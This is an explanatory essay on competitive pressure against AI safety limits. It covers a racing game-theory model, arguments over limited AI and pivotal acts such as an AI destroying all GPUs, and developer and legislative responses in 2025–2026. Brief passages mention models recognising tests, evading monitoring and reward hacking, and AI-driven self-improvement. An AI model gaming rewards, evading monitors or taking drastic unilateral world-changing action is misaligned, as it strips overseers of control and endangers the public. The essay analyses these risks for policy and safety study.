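The speed, money or capability that a developer gives up by limiting its AI is the *safety cost*. For example, agents that had to ask for confirmation finished less office work, and agents trained with MONA usually earn less reward. A developer that accepts this cost may fall behind one that doesn't. If the less careful developer then builds the most powerful system, the careful developer's limits won't protect anyone from it.

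Nobody has measured the full burden that safety precautions place on AI development, but Anthropic has published figures for parts of it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), safety work took 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. Anthropic also analysed more than a billion decisions by AI agents inside the company, and its monitors blocked about one in 47,000. Both figures are small, but they reflect the precautions Anthropic takes now, and a limit that people could rely on might be a far greater burden.

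### A race that rewards cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the worry into a small mathematical model. Its rules are:

- There are *n* teams, and each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which ends the race.
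- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works.

The number *e* is the teams' *enmity*, which runs from 0 to 1. At 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Both start with a safety level of 0.8, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. This is worth 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, because a winner's AI works 80% of the time and losing is worth nothing. The cut costs the team 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, because the extra risk matters only if it wins. So it makes the cut, its rival does the same, and they continue until neither can gain by changing its safety level alone. Game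 theorists call that point a *Nash equilibrium*, and here it is:

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. In this case it gives a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of a disaster is 50%. Each team's average score is 0.25, half of what it would get if both had kept to complete safety. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time and so has less reason to worry about the risk its own AI would pose. Safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of a disaster rises to 80%. If enmity drops to *e* = 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, but five still face a 60% chance of disaster.

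Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by gambling. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, it sets its safety at 0.3. If it chose 0.4, the runner-up could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.1, which is better for the runner-up than losing. The formulas give these chances of disaster when *e* = 1:

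| µ | Teams | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.5% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception in the table is the middle column at µ = 10. There, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

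### Which assumptions produce the danger?

The worst figures depend on µ = 1, which means that complete safety sets a team back by the full gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams. If it set a team back half as much, the race would be equivalent to one with µ = 2. For teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals', the risk would fall from 50% to zero with two teams and from 80% to 60% with five. Research that makes limits slow a team less therefore reduces the pressure to drop them, even if it doesn't make the limits stronger. If 6% of a company's research computing were enough for complete safety, real races would probably look more like the bottom rows of the table, but nobody knows how much complete safety would require.

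The model also runs only once and has no near misses. Real developers can learn from recoverable accidents, as OpenAI did when it cut many of its models' internet connections after the break-in of July 2026. They may also need some safety to have a product at all, as a commenter argued in *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the model. An airport assistant that attacked strangers would lose its customers, but this incentive covers only the faults that customers notice.

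Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a team that binds itself in advance, but their rules are enough to work out the result. Suppose one of the two teams publicly and irrevocably commits to complete safety. If its rival chooses safety level *s*, the rival wins with probability 1 − *s*²/2. The rival's average score is then *s* × (1 − *s*²/2), which is highest when *s* is about 0.82. The chance of a disaster drops from 50% to about 12%. The committed team now wins only a third of the time, but its average score still rises from 0.25 to 0.33 because its AI always works.

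With five teams, the same promise barely helps. The other four settle at a safety level of about 0.25, the committed team almost never wins, and the chance of a disaster is still about 75%. Unilateral restraint therefore makes much more sense for a company with one serious rival than for a company with four.

### Will customers choose the AI with fewer limits?

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will defeat limits that leave every action to a person. The argument uses Amdahl's law, which relates the speedup of one part of a process to the speedup of the whole. If a person's checks take up half the time in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the overall speed, while a rival without the checks can go faster than that.

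As AI gets faster, human approval takes up a larger share of the total time a job needs. If an AI works on a job for nine hours and a person reviews the result for one hour, the review takes 10% of the time. If a later model does the same work in six minutes, the same review takes 91% of the time, and the company has a much stronger reason to drop it.

People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern reports that by about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, such as clicking on the wrong square. Customers mostly want the result anyway, just as a traveller would rather be at the airport than have excellent directions to it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, similarly argues that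 today's companies build agents because their users want them.

Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from and how long to think about a problem. An agent can also do whatever a tool can, by taking no action except to answer. Some critics reply that most of a model's intelligence comes from predicting fixed collections of text, which takes no agency. This reply is weaker now that reinforcement learning has produced large gains in models whose skill at predicting text hardly changed.

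But customers pay for predictability too. Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare, very costly failures may slow or stop the adoption of agents. Gwern's example of high-speed trading includes Knight Capital, whose staff struggled to find and stop a fault before the losses mounted. Trading firms let their algorithms act without approval but restrict what they can do, since a limit on order size adds no noticeable delay. Amdahl's law is therefore a strong argument against limits that make an AI wait for a person, but hardly an argument against budgets, sandboxes and lists of permitted contacts. A company could sell a fast agent with narrow powers and lose sales only where customers wanted the powers it withheld.

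### Could a short deadline favour a limited AI?

Some researchers see the race between developers as a reason to build a limited AI first, though it is usually seen as a reason to expect fewer limits. A careless company may build AGI only months or a few years after the first company learns how. That is too little time to work out what humanity values and build it into a machine, as Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal required. Arbital suggests that one job, such as curing cancer, is easier to describe than all human values. If so, developers should start with a limited AI and leave the larger project until there is time for it.

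Others doubt that the limited AI is easier to build. They argue that "what this agent wants" might have a short mathematical definition, whereas "no undesirable side effects" depends on a great many human judgements. Defenders of limited AI reply that nobody could check a machine's account of human values in situations far beyond human experience, because the people checking could be fooled. They say it is much easier to check whether a tumour has gone.

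In a discussion on Arbital's page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected to how much human input an AI that takes its orders from people would need. People would have to make every medium- or long-term decision. To decide well, they would have to consult other AI systems, which would need human decisions of their own. If each decision required three more, the fifth level down would have 243. Christiano preferred an AI that predicts what its user would say and asks only occasionally. He expected its errors to be mostly harmless, since the AI wouldn't need to understand people well to predict that they don't want to be killed.

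Yudkowsky answered that a strong search could find a plan that people would mistakenly approve and that would then kill them. He thought an AI acting on its own view of the good would more likely than not be much harder to build than a cautious one that carries out orders. He and Christiano never settled this. A company in a race would presumably favour Christiano's design because the AI would ask fewer questions, and the company would find out only later whether its predictions were good enough.

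### One act to end the race

A limited AI that cures cancer does not stop other developers from building something dangerous. Arbital's *Pivotal act* compares the situation to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, some good and some disastrous. However many useful lesser AIs are dealt first, the dealing continues. A *pivotal act* is an action that changes this, for example by preventing all hostile superintelligences or by greatly improving the odds that the first superintelligence is good.

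One pivotal act Arbital describes is for an AI to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Each copy would do about 27 years of thinking in a day, so the researchers could take their time over the safety problem while competing developers made little progress. Making a billion dollars or curing cancer wouldn't count as pivotal. For Arbital, the central question about limited AI is which pivotal act would let developers build an AI that does only that one thing and is much safer as a result.

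In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky said he would accept such an AI if it carried out the task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, and he thought that existing methods fell short of even this low bar. He also argued that no *weak* pivotal act exists, because a system too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop every other AI project on Earth. His example of a strong enough act is burning all the GPUs, the chips that train most AI systems.

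### Would any limit survive such an act?

Burning every GPU is among the most severe nonlocal effects anyone has deliberately proposed. Hospitals, weather services and film studios would lose their chips along with the AI laboratories. Each kind of limit has problems with a task like this.

A bounded goal is hard to write because "no dangerous AI anywhere" has to stay true for years. Like the broomstick, the AI could always do more to make a new project slightly less likely. The designers could instead give it a task that ends, such as building a machine that destroys chips, and leave the machine's use to people.

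A quantilizer is little help in shutting down an entire industry worldwide within a few months. No group of people has ever done this, so a plan that would achieve it would be extraordinarily rare under a base policy of ordinary human behaviour. For the quantilizer to find one, *q* would have to be so small that the limit on expected harm would give almost no protection.

An impact penalty would forbid the act unless the designers exempted it, just as they would have to exempt deflecting an asteroid. They could still penalise other large effects. According to Arbital, the act should prevent hostile superintelligences only temporarily, if possible, and its collateral damage should be acceptable. But someone would have to tell the AI which damage is acceptable.

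Limits on an AI's powers are the most likely to survive competition between developers. An AI that designs a machine needs great engineering skill but may not need to understand people. Arbital calls an AI that models human minds very little or not at all a *behaviourist genie*. Some proponents would go further and restrict what the AI thinks about to a few cubic feet of space, so that it never considers its operators or itself. Such an AI might still fill the room with waste heat because it ignores everything outside its cube, and nobody knows how to restrict a network's thoughts in this way. Arbital also warns that an AI can often derive a particular ability from more general ones, so withholding that ability may not work.

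If all this succeeded, the act would resemble the airport manager's order to ground every plane. Its effect would be enormous, but the AI would not have acted on its own initiative. The remaining danger would come from the people giving the orders, and Arbital concedes that an AI that obeys them is a continuing temptation.

### Should one developer decide for everyone?

The AI researcher Andrew Critch opposes the plan in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that other projects will probably build an unsafe one if allowed to continue, but he denies that the first careful developer should therefore shut them down by force. He argues that well before AGI, a company will probably develop AI with surprising abilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

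Critch argues that much of the harm would come from the intention alone. A company that planned to attack its rivals would have to hire people willing to do so. Those people would distrust other institutions and eventually one another, and they would feel pressure to use a powerful AI quickly, before anyone could stop them. Rivals would learn of the plan as staff left, and would fear for their equipment and their own safety. In the racing model, this amounts to higher enmity (*e*), because another team's success now threatens the losers. For two otherwise ignorant teams, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from zero to 50%.

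A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* asked what the team was supposed to do after melting the chips, when every government on Earth would treat it as an enemy. Defenders of the plan mostly accept that it is ugly and unlikely to succeed, but they think persuasion is even less likely to work. A reply to Critch's essay objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. A participant in *Pivotal acts means something specific* argued that even if heroic acts almost never solve complex problems, nobody can use that general rule to determine whether this case is an exception.

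Critch's prediction that demonstrations would move outsiders has since been partly tested. After the break-in of July 2026, members of both parties in Congress proposed bills on advanced AI, including one to require an off switch. This is far more attention than the pessimists of 2022 expected. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists several of the bills, but none of those had become law by early December.

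### Shared defences and agreements between states

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch keeps the goal of getting the world onto a safer path but proposes that many institutions pursue it together. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers that appear to be running rogue AI. Different companies and states would design, build and install the parts, so no single group would change the world all at once.

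Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because it is vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Other readers pointed out that a system complicated enough to recognise a rogue AI would probably be complicated enough for the AI to hack. False alarms are also a problem. A network that checked a million data centres a day and wrongly condemned one in a million would destroy about one innocent data centre a day, perhaps in a country that had never agreed to take part.

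A developer with a safe and capable AI could use it for defence without disabling anything. The AI could produce vaccines, repair software and help rivals reach agreements. The developer might also grow faster than its competitors and keep its lead. Each of these jobs is an ordinary bounded task, so every limit on the AI stays in place. This option works only if defence can keep up with attack, and if safety measures don't slow the developer so much that a less careful project overtakes it.

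Governments could also agree to hold all developers to the same pace. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) doubted that a restrictive global treaty could be enforced, because the benefits of AI and the advantage to a country that cheated would both be so large. The racing model supports their worry about cheating but shows what a treaty could achieve. If an agreement held all five teams to complete safety, each team's average score would rise from 0.04 to 0.2, so every team would gain from signing as long as it believed the others would comply.

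### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Developers' own rules take rivals into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. The clause is reasonable for one company, but if every company had it, a single careless release could lead them all to loosen their safeguards, much as each cut in the racing model prompts another.

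The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when it can't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi, reproduces a list of complaints from a critic, Nathan Calvin, that includes this change. Calvin also objected to the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing costly choices the company had made, including delaying the Mythos model, applying strict filters on biology and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi, a frequent critic of the company, agrees that these choices came at substantial cost.

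Competition has not eliminated Anthropic's precautions, but the company will no longer promise to stop if its competitors continue. Under the racing model, dropping that promise would be a mistake in a race between two developers, but the promise would have achieved little in a race among many. Several companies are now close to the lead.

OpenAI's conduct fits the model less well. In August 2026, Axios reported that the company had announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, and in September it suspended a longer list of work. OpenAI remained one of the leaders after both pauses, so a company near the front, at least, can pause some work for a few weeks without losing its position. Both pauses were much shorter than the time it might take to solve the problems described in the earlier sections.

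On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. WLRN reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. President Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". In the racing model, however, a binding rule needn't ruin the companies it binds. Two teams held to complete safety double their average score, so each can sincerely want the rule and still race until it takes effect.

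Developers kept racing. In November, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. At that pace, if a limit took a year to build and test, the systems would meanwhile advance as much as they used to in two years.

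In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. He adds that the estimates may be wrong or progress may hit a bottleneck. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

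### How would anyone measure the pace?

Rival developers who agree to limit how fast AI advances need a measure of progress that they can all trust. In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using the *pretraining loss*, which shows how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning (lower is better). Companies would agree not to lower it faster than a set rate, to guard against AI systems improving themselves without supervision.

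Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing the loss for successive Claude models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* reports the comparison, which also covers four OpenAI models. The capability score is an index that Anthropic uses internally:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
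| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three Claude models rose from 130 to 140 with almost the same loss. Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 also used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, so a rule based on very large amounts of computing would have missed them.

Kaplan's deeper objection is that developers would work around the limit, as an AI exploits a proxy. If they couldn't improve pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, where faulty rewards can teach an agent to pursue a high score. Larger pretrained models also did better on Anthropic's automated measure of misalignment, where lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. That trend is hard to interpret, as Kaplan admits, because the more capable models are also better at recognising tests.

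He would rather combine several measures: capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors based at the company. He also suggests a delay before a company uses a new model internally to build the next one. The figures are a convincing reason not to rely on pretraining loss alone. But rivals would have more to argue about with several tests than with a single number, and an agreement on pace won't last if each side can dispute whether the other is keeping to it.

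Measuring the pace of development may also speed it up. In the racing model, teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities, yet they need some of that knowledge to verify an agreement. Anthropic faced this conflict over the METR report. McCandlish said the company had redacted what was driving its acceleration partly because the details could show others how to go faster. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. An auditor who saw everything but published only whether a company had kept to its limit would reduce the conflict, if rivals trusted the auditor.

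### Can a law set the pace?

A law could spare companies from having to trust one another's promises. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups argued that voluntary agreements go only as far as the companies allow, and asked for binding standards and compulsory, independent audits.

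*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

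The power to limit growth is the closest of these provisions to what the racing model recommends, since it could apply the same restraint to every developer in the country. It would still need a measure that companies couldn't easily work around, which is the problem Kaplan raised about pretraining loss. Most of the draft's provisions would take effect 18 months after the law passed. If development continued at twice its earlier speed, companies would make about as much progress before the limits applied as they used to make in three years.

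Companies that want a slower race don't necessarily support the strongest rules. In October a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers became public. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act as it then stood and thought it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release. Zvi found it stronger in some ways and weaker in others, but doubted it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

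The executive branch can move faster. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors could find out whether a company was cutting corners to stay ahead, but requiring companies to hire them doesn't oblige anyone to slow down. American laws and deadlines also don't bind rivals abroad. In the two-team example, if one team must keep to complete safety and the law doesn't cover the other, the chance of disaster is about 12%, which is well below the 50% of an open race but still high.
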